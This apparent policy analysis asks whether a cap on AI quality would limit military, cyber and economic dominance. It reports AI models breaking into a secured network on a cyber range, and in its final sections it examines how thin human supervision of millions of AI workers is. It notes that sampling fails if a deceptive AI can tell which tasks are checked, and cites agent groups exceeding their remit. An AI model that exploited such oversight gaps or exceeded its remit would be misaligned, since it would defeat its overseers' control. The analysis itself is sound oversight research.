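Getting the price of fighter aircraft down that far may be hard. Most of the cost of building a fighter doesn't come from accommodating a pilot, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how the cost of military aircraft kept rising even though officials had expected computers and better manufacturing to lower it. The US Air Force now aims to buy thousands of cheaper uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its crewed ones.

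### Drone pilots and drones

The value of large numbers is clearer for small drones. Taran, who heads a Ukrainian school for drone operators, calls them indispensable for reconnaissance, correcting artillery fire and direct strikes. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16 million drones were made worldwide in 2025. That figure includes civilian drones, but it gives a sense of how many a large war could use.

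Suppose an army used all 16 million drones in a year, each for one half-hour flight. That would take 8 million hours of piloting, or about 4,000 full-time pilots working 2,000 hours each. Even if preparation and waiting took ten times as long as flying, 44,000 pilots would be enough. So over a year, the army would run out of drones long before it ran out of pilots.

Pilots become scarce when many drones have to fly at once. An attack by 100,000 drones in the same half hour would need 100,000 human pilots if each flew one, but copies of a single AI pilot could fly them all. This is probably the clearest military gain from having many AIs under a quality cap, because by Lanchester's square law a force's strength grows with the square of the number of units fighting at once.

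*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that narrow systems matter more in war than the largest language models. Its examples include programs that recognise targets, combine data from several sensors or plan flight paths. Drones built from commercial parts and guided by relatively simple onboard models can destroy tanks and aircraft that cost orders of magnitude more.

A cap on general ability or on training operations would not restrict target-recognition programs. The strictest kind of cap applies to each individual task, so it could ban a good target-recognition program. Such a ban would affect drone warfare far more than a limit on general intelligence would.

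Massed forces are also easy to target. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, explains that an army needs many troops in one place to take or hold an objective, but cheap drones make it deadly to gather them. Forces have to spread out, come together briefly to attack, and spread out again. RAND finds in its lessons from Ukraine that constant surveillance and long-range weapons have made attacking harder where the attacker can't control the air. Large numbers of AI-controlled drones would therefore help a state defend its own territory at least as much as conquer someone else's.

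### Replacing losses in a long war

The Allies won the air war over Germany in 1944 through greater numbers, though mostly not by getting better results in each battle. Horwood and colleagues report that in the first half of that year, the German air force lost 2,010 aircraft by day over Germany and destroyed 2,216 Allied ones. But American forces in Europe flew about 560,000 effective combat sorties in 1944, 11 times as many as in 1943, while Germany was running short of pilots and fuel and fighting on several fronts.

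In a long war, the number of weapons a side can keep in action is roughly

weapons in action = weapons made per month × average months each one lasts

A country that makes 50,000 drones a month, each lasting two weeks on average, will eventually have about 25,000 in action, regardless of how many it started with. Doubling production doubles that number, which raises fighting strength fourfold under Lanchester's square law but only 1.6-fold under Hartley's exponent of 0.7.

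An AI workforce may therefore eventually matter most in arms production. Layton, a fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, describes a concern that a long war would favour China because US industry couldn't quickly replace combat losses. Even under a cap, AI managers and engineers could first help existing factories produce more. After that, output would depend on how fast factories and robots can multiply. If they doubled every year, a country one year ahead would have twice its rival's output.

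### Weapons research

A million AI engineers could design many weapons, but someone still has to build and test each one. The larger the share of development time spent on building and testing, the less the engineers speed it up. Suppose a small drone takes two weeks to redesign and two days to build and test. If unlimited AI engineers made the redesign almost instant, the army could try a new version about every two days instead of every 16, or eight times as often. The gain would be much smaller for a fighter jet that takes years to build and test.

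*The LLM Mirage* predicts that this faster learning will help armies refine their tactics as well as their equipment. Faster learning would favour cheap weapons that an army can afford to lose in tests.

AI quality matters more for developing a new type of weapon, as it does for developing a new type of AI model. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Their warning mainly concerns superhuman AI. They also note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. Those delays would hold back capped AI at least as much.

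### Analysis and planning

Armies employ many people to read reports, compare options and write orders. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, which follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow for modern war. It describes AI that combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, so that decisions take minutes instead of days.

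Human-level AI is good enough for most staff work, and it can give commanders the speed they lack. If a staff takes two days to plan an operation and the troops take one day to carry it out, planning in minutes lets the army act every day instead of every third day. Even faster planning would gain almost nothing, since the troops would still need a day to carry out each operation.

AI could also free support troops to fight. According to MacKay, the Allies in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 had about eight support troops for every ten who fought. If AI workers and robots had done all the support work equally well and everyone else had fought, the fighting force would have been 1.8 times as large and, under the square law, 3.2 times as strong. Without robots the gain would be much smaller, because much support work is driving, carrying and repairing things.

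Adding more AI analysts eventually stops helping, because they can't analyse information they don't have. A weaker argument for this limit is mathematical: combining data from many sensors is a type of problem that no known method can always solve quickly. That concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that finding a hidden tank is usually hard. RAND expects a mixed system of command to survive, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, because each level knows things the other doesn't. RAND also imagines AI that specialises in confusing the enemy by directing decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead.

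### Network break-ins at $168 an attempt

AI has recently become good at cyber operations and cheap to use for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range, a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

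The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. At that price, $1 million would buy about 6,000 runs. The fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack because the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model failed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may not be much better at avoiding detection. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now.

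The difference between the models suggests that a model has to be good enough before extra copies help much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so running more copies of it might have achieved little. Once a model can get past a certain level of defence, an attacker can send copies against thousands of networks at that level, and numbers become the main advantage.

Whether a human-level cap would ban GPT-6.2 Astra depends on where the cap is set. A median-worker cap probably would, because breaking into a well-secured network unaided takes a skilled specialist. A top-expert cap might allow the hacking, since expert human teams also break into company networks, but it could still ban the model for its other abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes its predecessor as having helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. However, a developer could remove the superhuman mathematics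 and keep the hacking, so a top-expert cap might leave the military threat in place. The Sanders and Casar bill addresses hacking more directly by listing it among its banned precursor traits.

Defenders can run the same models as attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker's and the defender's AI each find 90 percent of them. If they search independently, the attacker can expect to find nine flaws that the defender missed. If both use copies of the same model and find the same 90, the attacker finds none that the defender missed. Copies tend to miss the same things, which is a weakness in research but would help a defender who searches first and repairs the flaws it finds in time. RAND also expects AI to help defenders by removing flaws before anyone installs the software, but it warns that an attacker who takes over the AI guarding a network gets access to everything on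 it.

### Nuclear weapons, communications and procurement

None of these advantages would necessarily let a state defeat a nuclear power. If an attacker destroyed 99 percent of a country's 200 warheads in a surprise attack, the two that remained could still destroy two cities. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one (0.9995^200 ≈ 0.90).

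RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists the stability of nuclear deterrence among the things AI could affect. Millions of AI analysts could search satellite images for missile launchers far more thoroughly than people do. But they couldn't find a submarine that no sensor had detected, and the other side could use its own AI workers to move launchers and operate decoys. A capped workforce therefore seems unlikely to reach 99.95 percent, though a breakthrough in sensors or a successful cyber attack on nuclear command could change that. Deterrence is less useful against smaller harms, such as network break-ins, because few governments would start a nuclear war over them.

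An AI workforce in distant data centres depends on communications. CSIS expects China to attack American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range weapons. A drone that loses its link needs enough onboard computing to continue alone, which makes it more expensive or less capable. Drones also need batteries, explosives and spare parts at the front, and enemy drones can attack the trucks that carry them.

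Armed forces may also be slow to buy and organise what AI makes possible. The US military is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target for the command to start work by 1 October 2027. Ten months is fast for a large bureaucracy to set up a new headquarters, but AI took only eight months to go from first beating the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network to beating its hardest one.

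Diplomacy is slower still. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts now have two years to write a text. If drone production keeps doubling every 2.7 years, annual output will by then be about two-thirds higher than today. The governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

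## Testing whether a lead in computing power becomes lasting dominance

A country could also come to dominate others without fighting them if its economy grew far larger than theirs. Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If a quality cap holds every country's AI to the same standard, the economic route to that position depends mostly on who has more chips, energy and factories. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a lead in those resources would grow or fade.

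### Growth that rises with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leading AI country could reach that position through growth alone. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. AI workers could change this, because output buys more of them and growth speeds up. Davidson illustrates the effect for economies that neither trade with nor copy one another:

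*Y*(*t*) = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* × *Y*0 × *t*)

*Y* is output at time *t*, *Y*0 is output at the start, and *k* is how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output has a vertical asymptote at *t* = 1 / (*k* × *Y*0), where it becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, but growth towards it shows how a lead widens.

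Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and *k* is 0.1 a year. The leader's growth starts at 20 percent a year and the follower's at 10 percent, and the leader's asymptote is five years away. After two and a half years, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, a gap of 3 to 1. After four and a half years, they are 20 and 1.82, or 11 to 1. For any starting ratio *q* and any fraction *f* of the time to the leader's asymptote, the gap is

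(*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

| Time elapsed, as a share of the leader's time to the asymptote | Growth of the leader's output | Gap if it starts at 2 to 1 | Gap if it starts at 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 3 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 10-fold | 11 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 100-fold | 101 | 5 |

So a slim lead makes little difference until the leader's economy has grown enormously.

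The equation probably exaggerates the effect, because it makes each doubling of output take half as long as the one before. The estimate of returns to research from the earlier growth calculations implies that each doubling takes 80 percent as long. At that rate, a 2 to 1 gap widens to 3.7 to 1, rather than 11 to 1, by the time the leader has grown tenfold.

### Trade, supply chains, copying and precedent

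One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it tried to grow without trading partners, the countries that produce the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it.

Davidson replies that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could still outgrow the rest, and that AI might lift the leading country above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 percent.) The comparison is loose because Britain started from a much smaller share.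 An alliance seems more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale.

No country is self-sufficient, however. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-printing machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A country that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could threaten a break to negotiate better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, which Davidson finds more plausible.

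Davidson thinks a leader might accept the loss because it would recover quickly. But that depends on growth rates that a cap may rule out. Recovering from a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings. If output doubled every week, recovery would take 11 days. If it doubled every year, which is already fast for an economy run by human-level AI, recovery would take 19 months, and few governments would survive a loss of that size for that long.

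Recent evidence supports the objection. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency in the US chip industry unrealistic, but argues that second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China, which also has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres.

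China would still probably lose more from a break. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The estimate is based on tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and on modeling both a shock in Taiwan and a separation of the two economies. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war over Taiwan would reduce output in the first year by 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States. These figures describe whole economies, so they don't mean that American AI would suffer less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

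Davidson's third objection is that followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train a model on the output of any model they can buy access to, and they can take apart any robot they obtain to learn how it works.

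A government could try to stop this, but it would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson expects the pressure to sell to be strong because AI workers are most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, and most of those are abroad. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany.

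Davidson can imagine a small group that had seized power making the effort anyway, or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries and extended today's export controls on chips. Smugglers already evade those controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

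Chip sellers push in the same direction. Nvidia's chief executive said in March that the company would restart production of its H200 chip for Chinese customers, according to the Institute for Progress. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described American policy as divided between making deals with China and firmly enforcing the export controls, and forecast a policy between the two.

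The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that members might take the risk, or use AI to make binding promises. Davidson is most convinced by the replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

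Davidson concludes that diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, is the strongest of the four objections. The leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, and Davidson is unsure whether any country would make that effort. A country that did get far ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

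### Who has the computing power

The United States has a very large lead in chips. The national figures come from Epoch AI, except for the American share in the first half of 2026, which comes from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The company figures come from Epoch AI and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Country or companies | Share of AI computing power | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
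| United States | 72% | Capacity added since 2022, by location |
| United States | 78% | Capacity added in the first half of 2026 |
| China | About 10% | Capacity added since 2022, including Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Chips owned at the end of 2025 |

Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two Chinese figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, about a third of the country's total, which would be near 2 million. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million worldwide, so China would have about 12 percent.

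China has about 18 percent of chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because its chips are weaker. It is also unlikely to close the gap soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

The American lead over China in computing power is therefore about 7 to 1, but China would still have more workers when humans and AI are counted together. By the earlier estimate, the world's chips from 2025 and 2026 could do the work of 50 to 250 million people. If the national shares apply to those chips, the United States would have 36 to 180 million AI workers and China 5 to 25 million. China has roughly 740 million human workers and the United States about 170 million. If both countries' computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a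 year, the American total would overtake the Chinese one after about one and a half to three years. The real date would be later, because this calculation assumes that every chip runs AI workers and that they can do any job.

The five companies in the table own most of the world's AI chips but rent many of them to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible. Before rivals caught up with its AI, the company would have to build more machinery and buildings than the rest of the world has, which is about $400 trillion worth. Starting from $1 trillion, that takes nine doublings. Davidson's example allows nine months, or one doubling a month. At one doubling a year, it would take nine years, giving a government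 plenty of time to intervene.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Sytsma (2026) studies the same question in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, using a model in which technology does spread. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. The term describes a difference in resources. It doesn't imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or could turn its wealth into political or military power.

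The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. In some versions it also follows a gap in other capital, such as machines and buildings. The gaps affect one another:

- Better technology leads to wider deployment, with strength ρ (rho).
- Wider deployment teaches developers how to improve the technology, with strength β.
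- Higher income pays for more hardware, with strength μ (mu).
- Each gap also changes by itself at a rate λ. A negative λ means that copying, investment or market saturation closes the gap. A positive λ for technology means that better AI helps to build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma separates four cases according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

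| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Scarcity slows the leader, unless its income soon pays for more hardware |
| **Slow investment** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and technology can gradually reinforce one another |

With plenty of hardware and a negative λ for technology, the lead grows if

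β × ρ > λ(technology) × λ(deployment)

Sytsma tests this with AI that is no more productive than a person and gaps that would shrink by nearly a fifth a year if left alone. Both rates are −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. With strong feedback of 0.9 in each direction, the left side is 0.81, so the lead grows. This "development flywheel" is important for judging a cap because it can work without superhuman or self-improving AI.

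If hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

β × μ > λ(technology) × (λ(hardware) + μ)

In the same example, μ is 0.1 and λ for hardware is −0.2, so 0.09 is still greater than 0.02. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader if its higher income lets it buy more chips than the follower can.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The 4,000 runs covered fast and slow investment, each with an initial head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma classed a lead as severe if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

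Across all runs, the lead eventually faded in 21 percent, kept growing but stayed below 100-fold in 28 percent, and reached 100-fold in 51 percent. A longer head start barely changed how often the lead faded, but it made 100-fold leads more common. With fast investment, they rose from 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one.

| Main driver | Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | Share |
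|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment improving technology | 2 | Less than 1% |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. The deployment loop rarely produced a severe lead on its own because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment in hardware took over.

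These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not forecasts. The technology rate λ was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, had a positive rate and therefore a built-in intelligence explosion. Because a positive rate always makes the lead grow in this model, every run in which the lead faded must have come from the other 1,500 or so, and the two groups can be separated.

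| Outcome | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | 0% | 56% |
| Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Lead reaches 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to a capped world, and its results are much less alarming than the headline result. Across both groups, when the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years. However, the right-hand column may not apply even with a cap, because AI researchers as good as top human experts might still start an explosion in efficiency, which would give the leader more AI workers per chip.

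The follower can also do more to limit the gap if there is no intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested policies that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. A medium-strength effort to restrict the leader's access to computing power and slow its growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of cases without an explosion, but in only 6 percent of cases with one. Limiting where the leader could sell and deploy its AI prevented that gap in 15 percent of cases without an explosion and less than 1 percent with one. Starting earlier generally helped, especially when there was an intelligence explosion.

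### What perfect substitution does to the result

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, so human work is never a bottleneck. This assumption favours lasting dominance because it means a lead in deployment translates fully into a lead in productivity.

An appendix relaxes the assumption. If a country has *n* AI workers of human productivity for each person, 1 percent more of them raises its effective workforce by *s* percent, where

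*s* = *n*^ε / (1 + *n*^ε), and ε = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI workers and people. With 100 AI workers per person and σ at 2, *s* is 0.91, so nearly the whole advantage remains. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing of dominance but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

However, the appendix describes *s* as rising towards 1 when AI workers become numerous, which is true only if σ is above 1. With σ at 0.5, *s* is only 0.01 at 100 AI workers per person, so a tenfold lead in AI workers would give almost no advantage. Jones and Tonetti's value of σ for the whole economy is lower still, at 0.3. The RAND result therefore fits much better with a cap at the level of top experts, under which AI could do nearly every job, than with a cap at the level of the median worker.

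### Whether a cap narrows a lead or fixes it in place

A cap would probably narrow differences in quality quickly, because followers could keep improving after the leader reached the limit. The computing needed to train a given model halves every four and a half months, so a country with a tenth of the leader's training capacity could reach the cap about 15 months after the leader if its software were equally good.

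A country that copies a model still needs the chips to run it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more computing power, and argued that the computing lead mattered more for economic change. A cap on AI quality would make this combination of equal models and unequal computing power permanent.

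Sytsma's model suggests that if a cap removed the technology gap entirely, the hardware gap could widen only if reinvestment (μ) exceeded the rate at which the follower caught up. It doesn't exceed that rate anywhere in Sytsma's ranges. At the middle of those ranges, a 7-to-1 lead in hardware would shrink to about 2.7 to 1 in just under four years.

While export controls on China hold, a hardware lead seems more likely to last than Sytsma's model suggests. The American share of new computing power has been rising, from an average of 72 percent since 2022 to 78 percent in early 2026. Sytsma based the catch-up rate on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres, but China also needs machines and memory chips that the controls keep it from buying. Chinese AI companies also have less to reinvest. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as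 OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

A cap would also remove the chance that a country with few chips invents a much better type of AI and overtakes the leader. The follower could gain only by running more AI workers on each chip. To offset a 7-to-1 disadvantage in hardware, its software would have to be seven times as efficient. If efficiency improved as fast as the price of AI performance has fallen, 13-fold a year, that would require a software lead of about nine months. Such methods would be hard to keep secret from the leader for long.

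The contest would depend on industrial capacity as well as chips. Once AI workers of equal quality are plentiful, the country that can build factories, power stations and robots fastest has an advantage, and Rhodium Group says China has vast production capacity and a protected home market. Davidson also thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI and success required a huge industrial build-out. A quality cap could therefore leave the United States ahead in AI workers and China ahead in the machinery they need. Each would then have something the other could not quickly replace.

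## Checking whether people can still supervise AI workers who far outnumber them

Whichever country has more AI workers still has to keep them under control. Supervisors need time to understand each worker, even if a quality cap makes this easier, as the cap's supporters expect. The cap also doesn't increase the number of supervisors.

### Two hours of attention a year

Suppose 10,000 people supervise 10 million AI workers. (Ten million is the low end of the earlier estimate for paid use of the chips shipped in 2025 and 2026.) If each supervisor works 2,000 hours a year, the attention available for each AI worker is

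10,000 × 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 2 hours a year

An AI worker that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, and a person watches it for about 0.02 percent of that time. A manager who did nothing but supervise ten employees could give each one 200 hours a year.

By Epoch AI's figures, an AI generates about 4 million tokens, or 3 million words, to do one person's daily work. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 200 hours, so a supervisor's two hours would cover 1 percent of a single day's output. The supervisor could skip the intermediate reasoning, which makes up most of those words, and read just the finished work, but then wouldn't know how the AI arrived at it. If the number of AI workers grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of supervisors stayed the same, the two hours would shrink to less than eight minutes after three years.

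Much research on supervising AI concerns output too advanced for people to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes that advanced. A quality cap should keep most output within an expert's understanding, so volume would be the main difficulty.

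### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

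| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total (start = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing them (start = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to 65, so people did more careful reviewing, but output grew faster. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

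Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to quick bug fixes than to new features. This is fairly good evidence that lighter review doesn't immediately break ordinary software, but much weaker evidence about hidden faults, because a team only undoes a change after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

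AI companies seem to be going the same way. Bodkin and colleagues find that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of this requires the person to understand the work.

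Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. If each of those changes took as much human time as before, the same staff could handle only 14 percent more changes than if every change needed a person (1 / 0.88 = 1.14). To handle 1,000 times as many, the company would have to cut the share that needs a person to 0.1 percent or spend far less human time on each of those changes.

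Thorough human supervision therefore limits how much AI workers can produce. An assessor can't consistently assume both that people will check AI work thoroughly and that output will grow as fast as the number of AI workers.

### Sampling, escalation and AI supervisors

Organisations with too few supervisors can check a random sample of the work, review only the most consequential decisions, or use AI to supervise AI. To compare these options, suppose that each of the 10 million AI workers completes 1,000 tasks a year. The supervisors then have 20 million hours to oversee 10 billion tasks.

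**Sampling.** At half an hour per task, people can check 40 million tasks a year, or 0.4 percent of the total. If the AI makes a particular mistake in one task in a million, it makes 10,000 such mistakes a year, and the sample will contain about 40 of them. Sampling can reveal rare faults like this if they recur and reviewers recognise them. But a single disastrous task has only a 0.4 percent chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer may not see it until after the damage is done. Sampling also fails if a deceptive AI can tell which tasks people will check.

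Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding as well. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of research, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and behaviour, but they don't have to explain things that nobody in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does. If they fail, they must stop developing it until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release products.

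If understanding one piece of work took 20 hours, 10,000 people could not audit everything. They could understand only 1 million pieces a year, or one for every ten AI workers.

**Escalation.** If only one task in 10,000 is consequential, there are 1 million tasks to escalate, and people can spend 20 hours on each. This assumes that a filter can identify those tasks in advance. If it misses 1 percent of them, 10,000 consequential tasks go ahead without human review.

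It also assumes that serious harm comes from single decisions that look serious. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to system-wide failures. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines cases in which groups of agents exceeded their remit and concludes that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe together.

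Suppose one AI supervisor can watch 100 AI workers. Then 100,000 AI supervisors are enough, and they add only 1 percent to the workforce. Each person oversees ten AI supervisors and can give each one 200 hours a year, like the manager with ten employees.

Using AI supervisors is the only one of the three remedies that checks every task, but the supervisors have to notice what the workers get wrong and report it honestly. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem, and say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight, the main set of research methods for this, in production. A cap should make the problem easier, since those methods are mostly for supervising AI that is better than its supervisors, but it doesn't solve the problem of supervisors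 and workers sharing the same faults.

### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to miss the same things because they share their training, whereas ten people checking a document have different educations, memories and habits.

Suppose any single reviewer misses a fault 10 percent of the time. If *c* is the share of cases in which all copies react alike, the chance that all *k* copies miss the fault is

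*c* × 0.1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1^*k*

| Number of reviewers | Independent people (*c* = 0) | Copies that react alike half the time (*c* = 0.5) | Copies that always react alike (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 5% | 10% |

With *c* at 0.5, a second copy helps, but further copies add almost nothing. The column for people is too optimistic because people also share misconceptions. Copies with different instructions and memories won't always react alike, so the real difference between people and copies is smaller than the difference between the outer columns.

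Shared faults matter even more in the workers than in the reviewers. Suppose each of 10 million workers has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any given day. If they are separate people, there will be about 1,000 incidents every day, which employers, insurers and courts can handle. If they are copies that always react alike, the average is the same, but there may be no incidents for 27 years and then 10 million on one day. The trigger might be a software update, an unusual market price or a misleading document that all the copies read.

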